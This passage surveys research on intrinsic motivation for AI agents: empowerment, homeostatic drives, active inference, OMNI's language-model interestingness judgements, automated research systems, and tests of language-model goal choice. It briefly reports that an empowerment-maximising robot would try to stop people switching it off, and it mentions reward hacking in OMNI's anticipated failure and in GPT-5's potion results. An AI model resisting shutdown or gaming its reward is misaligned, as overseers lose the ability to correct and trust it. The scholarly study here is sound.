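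Belikov makes the same point about a switch with many settings, and extends it to conversation. If two agents send each other arbitrary messages and each reliably gives a different reply to each message, both control what they hear next. They can reach the maximum empowerment their vocabulary allows without exchanging anything useful. Belikov thinks changing the agent is unlikely to solve this, and proposes changing the environment instead. Every action would use energy, and below a critical level the agent's controls would become unreliable, which would lower its empowerment until it recharged. This is a plan for an experiment, and even if it works, the overnight robot would probably charge its battery and go back to the shelf.

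An agent's empowerment also depends on which differences between sensations count. Wilson and colleagues calculated it for a simulated T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. At the start, left and right each offer an even chance of cheese, so the agent has only two distinguishable options and 1 bit of empowerment. After it visits the cue, all three moves have different, predictable results, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits.

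They had to simplify the maze to get these figures. A standard software version records position, reward and context separately, which makes 24 possible observations. Each move then leads to different observations, so empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about. That would remove trivial differences, such as the order of the cups, but only by giving the agent a prior standard of what matters.

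### Whether zero marks the edge of survival

Guckelsberger and Salge go much further, arguing that empowerment could meet Froese and Ziemke's two requirements for a machine with its own point of view, provided that the machine's existence is already precarious. A system that has to maintain itself must be able to act on its surroundings and sense the effects. If its empowerment falls to zero, it can't do anything to recover and depends on outside help, so zero empowerment marks the edge of its viability. By keeping its empowerment above zero, the system also preserves its ability to keep it there, which Guckelsberger and Salge compare to the way a living thing maintains its own organisation.

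They prefer empowerment to battery level as a measure because switching off a robot reduces its empowerment to zero even if its battery is full. They add that a robot built to maintain its empowerment would try to stop people from shutting it down. Empowerment also falls before any damage occurs. On a narrow bridge in a strong wind, an agent near the edge is more likely to be blown off than one in the middle, so its expected future control is lower even while it is intact. In an earlier simulation by Guckelsberger and Polani, agents that maximised empowerment survived severe energy shortages without the programmers having to define death as something to avoid. The curious game-playing agents, by contrast, avoided dying only because restarting returned them to familiar parts of the game, where they earned little curiosity reward.

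But Guckelsberger and Salge admit that maximising empowerment "will not, of itself, bring about such a precarious existence". A designer has to specify the danger, or it has to arise from what the agent depends on. They also assume that a boundary between the agent and the world already exists, whereas a cell makes its own. They therefore claim only that maximising empowerment steers a system towards safety if that system could fall apart.

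Even this weaker claim has problems, because an agent can lose control without ceasing to exist. A switched-off robot has zero empowerment, but its empowerment returns to 2 bits when someone switches it on again. Guckelsberger and Salge reply that the robot would eventually decay if nobody switched it back on. But a robot with 2 bits of empowerment would also decay unless it used some of its options to repair itself.

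In Wilson and colleagues' maze, an awkward case for empowerment, both arms are traps where the agent observes the same thing forever, whatever it does. An agent that gets endless cheese has 0 bits of empowerment, the same as an agent that gets endless shocks. The cheese in this maze never runs out, though a defender of empowerment could correctly say that the first agent would be helpless if it did.

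The formula also doesn't specify whose options to protect. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) distinguishes an egoistic agent, which maximises its own empowerment, from an altruistic one, which maximises another agent's. An altruistic robot could use its last battery charge to open doors for another agent. Empowerment sometimes looks like self-preservation partly because the designer chose to have the agent maximise its own.

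Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, raises a related problem for maximum occupancy, a method that rewards an agent for having the widest possible variety of future actions and situations. In simulations, such agents avoid death because the programmer represents it as a state in which nothing further happens. Kiefer points out that physical death is a body breaking up into its surroundings, which increases disorder. An agent rewarded only for variety should therefore seek death, unless its model already separates it from everything else. This objection applies less to empowerment, which doesn't reward variety that the agent doesn't control, but empowerment also relies on a model that already separates the agent from its surroundings.

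Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, reverse the argument by starting with a vulnerable agent, one that can suffer damage and die. They argue that it will need control over its surroundings to survive for long. For such an agent, more empowerment should mean better survival on average. This claim is easier to accept than treating zero empowerment as death.

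Christov-Moore and colleagues also hope that mortal agents would come to care for others, because cooperation gives everyone more options. But in an experiment they cite, agents that could observe a partner's unmet needs did not help unless those needs formed part of the agents' own drive. This suggests that sharing a vulnerable condition is not enough to make agents help each other.

### Rewarding the repair of a deficit

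Animals don't need to calculate their options to know that they are hungry. Homeostasis is the regulation of internal conditions, such as temperature and blood sugar, within the range that keeps an organism alive. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn it into a reward in two steps. They first define a drive, which measures how far the body is from its ideal state, called the set point:

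D = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + … + |h_N* − h_N|ⁿ )^(1/m)

Each h is the current level of one bodily quantity, and each h* is its set point. The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D_before − D_after

For a robot whose only need is charge, setting n to 4 and m to 2 makes the drive equal to the square of the deficit. If the battery is 6 units short, the drive is 36. Adding 2 units reduces it to 16, which gives a reward of 20. When the battery is only 2 units short, the same 2 units give a reward of 4. Charge is worth more to a robot that has less of it, as food is to a hungry animal. If the robot also needs to keep its motor cool, and the motor is 6 units too hot, the first 2 units of charge give a reward of about 11.5 instead of 20.

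Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, but only if it gives less weight to later rewards. Otherwise, a loss now and an equal gain later cancel out, so the robot could let its battery run almost flat overnight, recharge it in the morning and end up with the same total reward as if it had kept the battery full. Discounting later rewards makes the early loss count for more than the later gain.

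The reward also accounts for actions that animals take before anything is wrong. In one experiment, animals were given a signal each day and then ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the signal came without the ethanol and the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to do the same.

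The overnight robot could learn about the leak in this way if water had already cut off its power several times. The animals had a week of mild chills to learn from, but a charger might flood only once. A drive makes charge rewarding to the robot, but the robot also needs a model of the building to predict that water will cut off the supply.

This reward gives little guidance to a robot whose needs are met. At the set point, the drive is zero and can't fall further, so no action earns a positive reward. A fully charged robot would have no reason to prefer the device to the wallpaper. An engineer also has to choose the need and its set point.

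### A network that needs what it classifies

In most homeostatic systems, the deficit is just another number the program tracks. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) instead describes a neural network designed so that its performance would suffer if it managed its needs badly. The network identified images of handwritten digits, or of clothing in a second version, and it needed a suitable learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower this rate, and digits from 5 to 9 could raise it. Too low a rate keeps the network from updating what it has learned, and too high a rate can make its learning unstable.

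At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network decided whether to "ingest" the digit it had just identified. The program simulated two copies of the network learning from recent images, one with the current learning rate and one with the rate that the digit would produce. If the second copy identified those images more accurately, the network ingested the digit. The learning rate began at 0.005 and changed in steps of 0.0005.

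Man and colleagues then repeatedly swapped two of the labels, so that, for example, every image of a zero now counted as a nine. They compared the needy network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate changed at random, running each 20 times. With no swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate. The needy network was only slightly worse with up to about 10 swaps in each pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the needy network kept improving. After a period of rapid change, however, the needy network tended to keep its high learning rate, and its accuracy sometimes suffered when the labels became stable again.

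Man and colleagues attribute the advantage to the network's having "skin in the game". A simpler explanation is that the network could adjust its learning rate, which should help it cope with changing labels. They didn't test the network against Adam, a widely used method that adapts the size of each learning step. They also didn't compare it with a network that ran the same self-test but could change its rate without needing a digit, which would show whether the need contributed anything.

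The network is also less vulnerable than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the digit the network identifies, correctly or not, determines whether its learning rate can go up or down. If it mistakes a 2 for a 7, the rate can only rise, and only if the simulation supports an increase. A misidentified digit can therefore deprive the network of a useful change but can't harm it. The network's measure of its own condition is how accurately it matches labels supplied by people.

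### The dark room

Active inference makes bodily needs part of an agent's predictions. It grew out of the free energy principle, which is associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Under this principle, as Kiverstein and colleagues describe it, organisms keep themselves in the states typical of their kind by minimising free energy, an upper limit on surprise. Surprise here means how improbable a sensation is under the organism's model, not a feeling. A fish on a riverbank is in a surprising state even if nothing is happening around it.

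The dark-room problem is an objection to the claim that organisms minimise surprise. If they did, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unpredictable would happen in it. The overnight robot would likewise stay in the empty corner. Salge and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem, in which agents whose motivations favour predictability tend to stay in stable surroundings unless the designer adds something to keep their behaviour varied.

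Defenders of active inference reply that the agent's model includes expectations about itself. An animal expects to be fed and warm, so a dark room becomes more and more surprising as it gets hungry. Agents also choose between plans by expected free energy, which Kiefer divides into a part for preferences and a part for information. In simplified form, the agent looks for the plan π with the lowest value of:

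G(π) = E[−log P(o)] − E[information gain]

P(o) is the probability that the agent's model assigns in advance to an observation o, and it is high for preferred observations. E is the average over the plan's possible outcomes. The information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state of the world.

Suppose the robot's model assigns a probability of 63/64 to finding its battery charged in the morning and 1/64 to finding it flat. The surprisal, −log₂ P(o), is then about 0.02 bits for a charged battery and 6 bits for a flat one. Suppose also that studying the device would provide 1 bit of information.

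| Plan | Cost of the battery reading | Information gain | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the corner until the battery is flat | 6.00 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Study the device until the battery is flat | 6.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Stay on the charger | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Study the device, then recharge | 0.02 | 1.00 | −0.98 |

The corner ranks last, and the best plan combines learning with staying charged. Information gain also gives the robot a reason to leave the charger, which a drive alone could not do. In Wilson and colleagues' maze, information gain sends the agent to the cue, which is worth 1 bit, even when the agent can plan only one move ahead and so can't foresee that the cue will lead it to the cheese.

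This answers the dark-room objection, but only because of the two probabilities assigned to the battery. If they were equal, the robot would incur no extra penalty for running flat. If a programmer swapped them, the best plan would be to study the device until the battery died. Kiefer acknowledges that in computer models these preferences work much like a reward added by the designer. In a living thing, they are supposed to describe the conditions its body needs, which leaves open what could play that role in a machine.

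### Why the mathematics needs a theory of meaning

Kiverstein and colleagues favour active inference, but argue that it can't account for meaning on its own because it applies to far too many systems. For example, two pendulums hanging from the same beam gradually come to swing in time. Active inference can describe each as inferring the other's movement and minimising free energy, yet nobody thinks the swinging matters to the pendulums.

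Living things also choose between sequences of actions by the free energy they expect each one to produce. This brings back the relevance problem, because an agent can't evaluate endlessly many sequences. Kiverstein and colleagues note that most active-inference models avoid the problem by giving the agent a short list of actions in advance. The robot in the example above began its calculation with a list of four plans.

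They turn to enactive theory, the approach behind Froese and Ziemke's requirements, to supply what is missing. On their account, an agent with a history of self-sustaining habits doesn't face an unlimited list, because its habits already make some things in its surroundings matter and leave others in the background. Those habits need not serve survival. Smoking, for example, can sustain itself as a habit while harming the smoker's body. The theory therefore allows for concerns beyond staying alive, which a battery level can't provide. It also implies that a machine could acquire pointless concerns, since a robot that habitually rearranges cups might satisfy the theory.

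Kiverstein and colleagues' main example is a simulated bacterium built by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues. It could swim forward or tumble to change direction, and it learned to move towards higher concentrations of a nutrient by balancing preferred sensations against information. Kiverstein and colleagues interpret falling free energy as a sign that the bacterium is doing well and rising free energy as a sign of trouble. The simulation shows that active inference can reproduce this behaviour. It doesn't test whether habits can narrow down an open-ended choice, because the bacterium had only two possible actions.

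Other enactive theorists doubt that the two approaches fit together. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer object that organisms go through lasting transformations, such as metamorphosis, whereas the mathematics describes systems that keep returning to the same set of states. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that the mathematics is an idealisation, which a real system can violate for a time and still follow on average. This is a fair defence of using it to describe animals, but it is less help in building an agent with concerns, and they leave the necessary formal models to future work. They also concede that the simulated bacterium may only model an autonomous agent, since it has no body and takes in no matter or energy to sustain itself.

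## Asking a language model what people would find interesting

Several of the rewards described so far would let the overnight robot spend its time rearranging cups. A person would see at once that one more arrangement isn't worth the trouble, but might struggle to write that judgement as a formula. *OMNI* (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), by Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), proposed getting the judgement from a language model instead. The paper's example of a learnable but pointless activity is moving silverware into slightly new positions. People constantly write about what interests or bores them, so a model trained on their writing should have picked up many of their standards. Two of the paper's four authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had earlier developed novelty search.

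### How OMNI chooses what to practise

OMNI starts with learning progress, which here means the recent change in how often an agent succeeds at a task. The software keeps two running averages of each task's success rate, one of which responds more slowly to new results, and measures the gap between them. The agent practises tasks with a larger gap more often. A falling success rate counts as well as a rising one, so the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting.

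Some tasks are easy to complete by accident, so the software first compares the agent with one that acts at random. If random actions complete a task 50% of the time and the agent completes it 60% of the time, the agent's adjusted success rate is 0.2, because its improvement of 10 percentage points is a fifth of the 50 points possible.

A language model then helps sort the tasks into interesting and boring ones. The program puts the task the agent does best into the interesting group and prompts the model to identify other tasks that would be boring for an agent with that skill. It repeats this with the agent's best unlabeled task until every task has a label. If the agent is good at collecting wood, for example, the model should label collecting two or more pieces as boring, which lets a different kind of task, such as placing a table, come next.

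Finally, the program multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose learning progress alone gives a weight of 0.6 to another arrangement of cups and 0.4 to the undescribed device. If the language model labels the cups boring, their weight falls to 0.0006. The robot then spends 0.0006/0.4006, or about 0.15%, of its practice on the cups instead of 60%.

### Three tests

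The main test used Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 tasks as interesting and mixed them with 90 boring ones and 1,023 impossible ones. The boring tasks were repeats, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one. The impossible tasks stood for anything far beyond the agent's current ability, and the software recorded a failure whenever the agent tried one.

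The second test used BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as going to a ball and then opening a door. Chains of up to five instructions made 1,364 kinds of task. The third test took place in a simulated kitchen with no fixed list of tasks. The language model GPT-4 suggested new tasks and wrote the conditions for checking whether the agent had completed them. For example, when an agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, GPT-4 suggested picking up the knife, slicing the potato and finding the coffee machine.

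The table gives the median number of tasks learned over 10 runs of each method. A task counted as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60% in the kitchen.

| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Crafter: interesting tasks (of 15) | Crafter: all tasks | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| By OMNI | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

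The count of all Crafter tasks is useful because it doesn't depend on which tasks the researchers called interesting. Agents that mostly skipped the repetitive tasks still learned more of them than agents that practised them, presumably because an agent that can reliably collect iron can also collect it twice.

The kitchen result is harder to interpret. The two comparison methods drew on randomly generated tasks of up to ten steps, most of which were too hard, whereas GPT-4 was told to produce tasks that were learnable as well as interesting. The gap between 13 and 2 therefore reflects GPT-4's ability to judge difficulty as well as any ability to judge what is worth learning. In BabyAI, the average success rate across all tasks stayed below 1% with every method.

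### Who decided what was boring

The researchers created the boring tasks in Crafter and also gave the language model, GPT-3, strong hints about them. In one of the prompt's three worked examples, the agent could already collect wood, and the example answers marked collecting two or three pieces as uninteresting. GPT-3 mainly had to extend this pattern to other materials and tools.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They converted each task description into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped similar descriptions and treated tasks in the same group as repeats. This worked about as well as the language model until they added combined tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. Combined tasks have longer descriptions, so they look distinctive when sentences are compared, but an agent that can already do both halves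 learns little from doing them in a row. The language model's advantage on these tasks is better evidence that it contributed some judgement of its own.

The researchers also compared OMNI with an "oracle", a hand-written rule that gave full weight to the 15 chosen tasks and 0.001 of the usual weight to the rest. OMNI performed almost as well, and nearly all the differences in Crafter and BabyAI were not statistically significant. This shows that the language model could replace the researchers' own list, which is useful because nobody could write such a list for a very large set of tasks. The comparison didn't test whether the list was right, or whether the model would do equally well where people have no list in mind. In BabyAI, the oracle counted only single instructions as interesting, partly because the agents hadn't mastered even those.

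Crafter normally includes hunger and enemies. Zhang and colleagues removed them, along with the survival tasks, because they considered finding food and fighting monsters off-topic skills that would add noise. For an animal living in that world, food would matter most, and a pickaxe would matter only if it helped the animal survive. In three shorter runs with survival restored, OMNI still came first and random choice last. The result therefore doesn't depend on removing hunger and enemies, but the researchers still scored agents by the tasks they completed, not by how long they lived.

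### Writing the tasks as well as judging them

In the kitchen, GPT-4 could only combine objects that the simulator already contained. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) gave language models more freedom by having them write the code for each task's world and reward. One model reads descriptions of related tasks from an archive, including failed ones, and proposes a new task, which another model turns into a program. A further check compares the result with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. A simulated robot then trains on the task, and the system revises the task if the robot fails.

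In the longest run, the system produced 200 rounds of tasks from three descriptions the researchers had written. The starting tasks contained no moving objects, but later ones included moving platforms, levers, and balls to kick at moving targets. The researchers assumed a robot could solve every task, because training one on them all would have taken too long. The run therefore shows how varied the proposals were, but not whether a robot could learn from them.

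Five shorter runs included training. In one, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the interestingness check rejected 1. After a robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. The programs that decided whether a robot had succeeded agreed with human judges 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 participants.

Removing the requests for interesting tasks, and the check that enforced them, made the system's output less varied. It also reduced the number of tasks that were both solved and interesting, but this measure is partly circular. Faldor and colleagues used a language model to judge which tasks were interesting, which favors a system that already selects tasks the same way.

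They concede that the system may be producing environments similar to some in its training data, although they searched online and found no matches. They also suggest that its judgement could generalise well beyond human data as the archive of discoveries grows, but leave this for future research. The tasks they describe don't settle how far the system departs from its training data. For example, a robot crossing a rainbow-coloured bridge with moving segments may be new, but the idea is familiar from platform games.

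### Selecting simulations by how they look

Researchers can also use image models to select what is interesting. In *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) used CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to search for interesting simulations of artificial life. Their method can look for a simulation that matches a phrase, one whose appearance keeps changing, or a collection of simulations that differ from one another. They acknowledge that the method still depends on a subjective choice, namely which representation to use as a stand-in for a human observer.

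"Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models" scored all 262,144 rules in a family of cellular automata that includes the Game of Life. A rule scored higher the less each frame resembled earlier frames. The Game of Life came in the top 5%. People have studied it for decades, so its rank is some sign that the score tracks human interest. But the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules, and without human ratings of the others, it is hard to tell how many of them people would find interesting.

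The method also found previously unseen patterns in Lenia, a smoother version of the Game of Life, and many of them resemble microscope images of cells and bacteria. This is a mixed result for the worry about borrowed relevance, because the patterns were new but looked like things people already photograph.

Captions may matter less than they seem to. When the researchers replaced CLIP with DINOv2, a model trained only on images, the collections looked only slightly less varied to them, while comparing raw pixels worked much worse. A model can therefore acquire standards from human photographs without learning anything people have written about them.

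In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, people chose the first target, such as "a flower", and told the model that proposed the later ones to be bold and creative. When the model could see all the earlier targets, it used the word "fragment" in each of its last four proposals in the run that started with "a flower". It had only about 4 billion parameters, so a stronger model might repeat itself less.

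### Systems that rate their own research ideas

Recognising a repeated task is easier than judging a research idea, whose value may become clear only years later. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that proposes and judges ideas in machine learning, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them. According to the prompts reproduced in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), the language model plays an ambitious PhD student who wants to publish, and rates each of its ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty.

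*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) prompts its model for ideas that resemble exciting grant proposals and lead to papers that top conferences would publish. The system's automated reviewer follows the guidelines of NeurIPS, one of those conferences. On papers from after its training cutoff, the reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66%, which matched the figure for human reviewers in an earlier study. Guessing would give 50%. The reviewer can thus reproduce the field's standards about as consistently as people do, which makes it a good tool for finding work that the field would currently accept.

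Yamada and colleagues submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, and people had selected the most promising outputs at each stage. The researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

The system's judgements of novelty were less reliable. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that the system labelled all ten of its ideas as novel, although several used well-known techniques, probably because its literature search relied on matching keywords. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by giving several novelty checks the relevant papers. The AI Scientist's checks then made the opposite mistake. Of 400 AI-generated ideas that researchers later carried out at least in part,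 the first version's check rejected 52% as not novel and the second version's rejected 39%.

A better procedure can fix much of this. Liu and colleagues broke each proposal into separate claims and compared each claim with earlier work. Their check rejected only 1.5% of the ideas that were later realised, and caught 97% of published papers disguised as new proposals. They tested it on AI research alone, and it checks only whether someone has already done the work.

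Language models asked to score novelty directly tend to choose the middle of the scale, which makes their scores little help in choosing which ideas to pursue. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) compared models' scores with human scores on a scale from 1 to 5 and found that the models mostly chose 3 or 4, even for ideas with no novelty. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) later tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found the same tendency.

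*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared a language model's ratings of research ideas with the ideas' later impact. Two systems each used a language model to generate 100 ideas, and one of them also drew on research papers published before June 2023. Jiang then scored each idea by whether it resembled papers from the following 30 months, giving more credit for papers with many citations or a place at a leading conference. The judging model gave the two systems almost identical overall ratings, 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, but the system that drew on papers scored 2.5 times as high on later impact.

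The ideas from that system that the judge considered more novel tended to have less impact, with a correlation of −0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound original, but the relationship is fairly weak and comes from one judge. An idea that nobody pursued also scores zero, however good it was, and Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity. The test shows that the judge was poor at predicting what researchers would do, but it doesn't show whether the judge could recognise what they ought to do.

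### The argument that the relevance is borrowed

All these systems take their standards from people, but the objection to them is more specific than that:

1. A model of interestingness gets its standards from human text and images, and from the instructions that people give it.
2. These sources reflect what people have found interesting in areas they have explored, given their own needs, abilities and knowledge.
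3. In an area that nobody has explored, the model must extend standards that people formed elsewhere.
4. Those standards may not fit the new area, or a learner that differs greatly from a person.
5. Without some other evidence, the model's judgements therefore give little reason to pursue one thing in that area over another.

Zhang and colleagues would accept the first two steps, since they see access to human standards as the main advantage of their method. Those steps show only that the relevance comes from human standards, so the dispute is over the other three steps.

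Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI has worked in practice, but doubt that it will generalise far enough. They argue that OMNI in effect predicts what a person would want to learn next, and that a machine may not learn from the same things. People and current AI systems learn in very different ways and start with different knowledge.

One of OMNI's own experiments supports this. Zhang and colleagues gave some Crafter tasks additional names, so that "collect wood" also appeared as "gather wood". GPT-3 labelled the second version boring, as a person who knew both words would. But the agent didn't know English, so it had to learn each name separately. Agents using OMNI learned 307 tasks, compared with 302 for agents using learning progress alone and 389 for agents using the oracle. When the researchers told GPT-3 that the agent didn't understand synonyms, agents using OMNI learned 393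 tasks.

The correction was easy only because the researchers had noticed the problem and could explain it in a sentence. They also had an oracle that showed how much the agent was missing, which nobody would have in an unexplored area.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber also point out that language models have no special insight into what they could still learn. A model can rate a text by outward signs, much as it would for any other reader, without knowing whether further training on that text would improve its own predictions. The two researchers think it is unclear how well a model could tell a promising direction from a dead end in areas people haven't explored. All general intelligences might eventually find the same things interesting, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber see no reason to assume today's models already do.

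Two papers on mathematics hint at this difficulty. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) found that the models whose ratings best matched people's on human-written problems did not reliably match them best on model-written ones. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) warns that a model may be remembering which results became well known.

### Whether the judgement can go further

A defender can reply that judgement often extends beyond the examples it came from. Besides verdicts on familiar topics, human writing includes accounts by people exploring what was then unknown, and general advice such as investigating a failed prediction or preferring an explanation that covers many cases. A model could apply that advice to something nobody has described.

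Some evidence supports a version of this reply. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system built on GPT-4.1 that predicts which of two research ideas will perform better in experiments. The researchers trained it on 6,000 pairs of ideas with known results and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. It chose correctly 77% of the time, and it beat human experts by a large margin on ideas about language processing. The researchers also tried it on unpublished ideas.

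The ideas were new, but their field had thousands of earlier results to learn from. Without the extra training, OpenAI's o3, a strong model at the time, did no better than guessing, even when it could look up papers. Good judgement about new ideas therefore seems possible, but here it depended on experience of how similar ideas had turned out. In an unexplored area, that experience doesn't exist until a person or system has begun exploring.

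This strengthens the case for combining human standards with the agent's own results. OMNI already does so, using labels from a language model and learning-progress figures from the agent's successes and failures. The two can also correct each other. In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-3 and GPT-4 the agent's different success rates on tasks with synonymous names. Both models inferred that the agent was treating these as separate tasks and relabeled them as interesting.

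Zhang and colleagues anticipate a weakness in the combination. A system trained to produce whatever the model rates as interesting may learn to get high ratings for tasks that aren't interesting. They suggest updating the model with more human ratings, which would help in areas where people can judge the results.

### The leak and the device

The leak near the charging point is a good case for borrowing human judgement. People have written a great deal about leaks, electricity and water damage, so a language model could identify the danger from a short description. Otherwise the robot would have to learn about the danger by losing power, perhaps permanently. Most of that writing came from people who had something to lose, such as a home or their safety, and the robot can use their conclusions without sharing their stakes.

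The undescribed device is a better case for the critics. A language model could sensibly advise the robot to find out what the device does, but it would give the same advice about any other undescribed device, so the advice wouldn't help the robot choose among ten of them. The robot's prediction errors would help, because they fall only for devices it is learning to predict, but they wouldn't show which of those devices are worth understanding.

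Multiplying the two signals, as OMNI does, doesn't always combine their strengths. Suppose the weights are the amounts of learning progress from the third visit, and the language model labels the leak interesting and the cups boring. The static and the empty corner have zero weight, so the robot's plans depend heavily on how the model labels the device, about which it has the least evidence.

| What the robot could attend to | Learning progress | Share of practice if the device is "interesting" | Share of practice if the device is "boring" |
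|---|---|---|---|
| Undescribed device | 0.30 | 96.8% | 2.9% |
| Slow leak | 0.01 | 3.2% | 96.6% |
| Shelf of cups | 0.05 | 0.02% | 0.5% |

If the device is labeled interesting, the leak gets only about 3% of the robot's attention, however urgent the language model rates it. A label of "interesting" leaves a weight unchanged, so the language model can make the robot neglect something but can't make it attend to something that teaches it little.

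The kitchen version of OMNI offers a way round this, because the language model can propose a task such as putting a cup under the leak. OMNI selects tasks for an agent to practise, so this task would have a high weight while the robot was getting better at it. But once the robot could place the cup reliably, its learning progress would fall to zero and it would move on to another task, whether or not the cup was full.

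## What language-model agents choose when no one sets a task

A language model might know which tasks people find interesting and still choose quite different ones when free to choose. Developers who use a model of interestingness, as in OMNI, assume that language models have absorbed human standards. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* that researchers had done little to test this assumption by comparing the goals that people and models choose. Their study compares them using a game about brewing potions.

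### Six potions

On each turn, a player picks one of six potions and then selects two or four ingredients in order. The flask fills if the recipe is right and stays empty otherwise. Players know how many ingredients each potion needs, but not that some recipes contain clues to others. After 12 practice turns with assigned potions, they have 144 turns to make whatever they like. They then take a surprise test on all six recipes.

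The researchers took results for 175 people from an earlier experiment and ran five models 50 times each on a text version of the game. One model, Centaur, had extra training on psychology experiments to make it imitate people. The people received no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, and the models' instructions didn't mention learning.

The last column of the table measures how evenly players spread their choices. It would be 0 for a player who always picked the same potion and 1.79 for one who picked all six equally often.

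| Player | Successful free turns | Correct on the test | Repeated the previous choice | Spread of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |

People tended to learn one recipe after another and then rehearse them in rotation. GPT-5 usually found a single recipe and kept using it, so it filled the flask more than twice as often as people did, but in the test it could typically make only one potion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, but it hardly ever got the recipe right. In all 50 runs, its most frequent choice was the first potion on the list. Gemini came closest to people and learned almost every recipe, but its test scores varied far less between runs than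 people's did between individuals.

Changing the prompt made only some models choose more like people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's spread of choices to 1.70, about the same as people's, and Qwen's to 0.73, but lowered GPT-5's to 0.04. Telling models to respond like a university student in a psychology study barely affected GPT-5 or Qwen and made Gemini cycle through the potions about five times as often as people did. Replacing the potions and ingredients with invented words didn't make the models' choices more like people's either.

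The text format doesn't seem to explain the difference. When GPT-5.4 played on a web page that matched the original game, it still repeated its previous choice 84% of the time, often with the same failed ingredients. In a second game, about when to abandon a goal, Gemini behaved much as people did, but the human data from that game were public, so Gemini may have seen them in training.

Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5's repetition as reward hacking, meaning that it exploited a known solution to get positive feedback. This is a little unfair, because nobody had told the models to learn. A model that read the instructions as a request to make potions did well by repeating a recipe it knew. Models probably read them that way out of habit, since developers mostly train them to complete tasks. Experience within the game had less influence on which goals the models chose, and their choices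 hardly changed when they could see only the most recent 12 turns.

These results raise doubts about OMNI but don't refute it, because OMNI uses a model to judge what people would find interesting, not what it would choose. A model that always picks the first potion might still correctly predict that a person would find doing so boring.

### Being told to choose

The potion experiment left the goal open, but it required the models to name one 144 times. An agent told to choose a goal can name any item on the list without caring about it. An activity that an agent takes up when nobody has asked it to choose one is better evidence of its inclinations. This is hard to arrange with a language model, because it produces nothing until it receives some text, and that text may already suggest what to do.

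In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave their agent no list of tasks but told it to propose a task in each run. The agent, which used Qwen3-4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters, then tried to solve the task by writing and running code. It could list, read and write files, and it saved a summary for later runs. The prompt also encouraged it to be curious and to explore the files around it.

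Left unsupervised, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and programs to recognise palindromes and prime numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to the model's training data, which is plausible because such programs are standard exercises for beginners. The agent's curiosity came from the prompt, since it looked at its files only when encouraged to explore, and it then often got stuck rereading the same ones.

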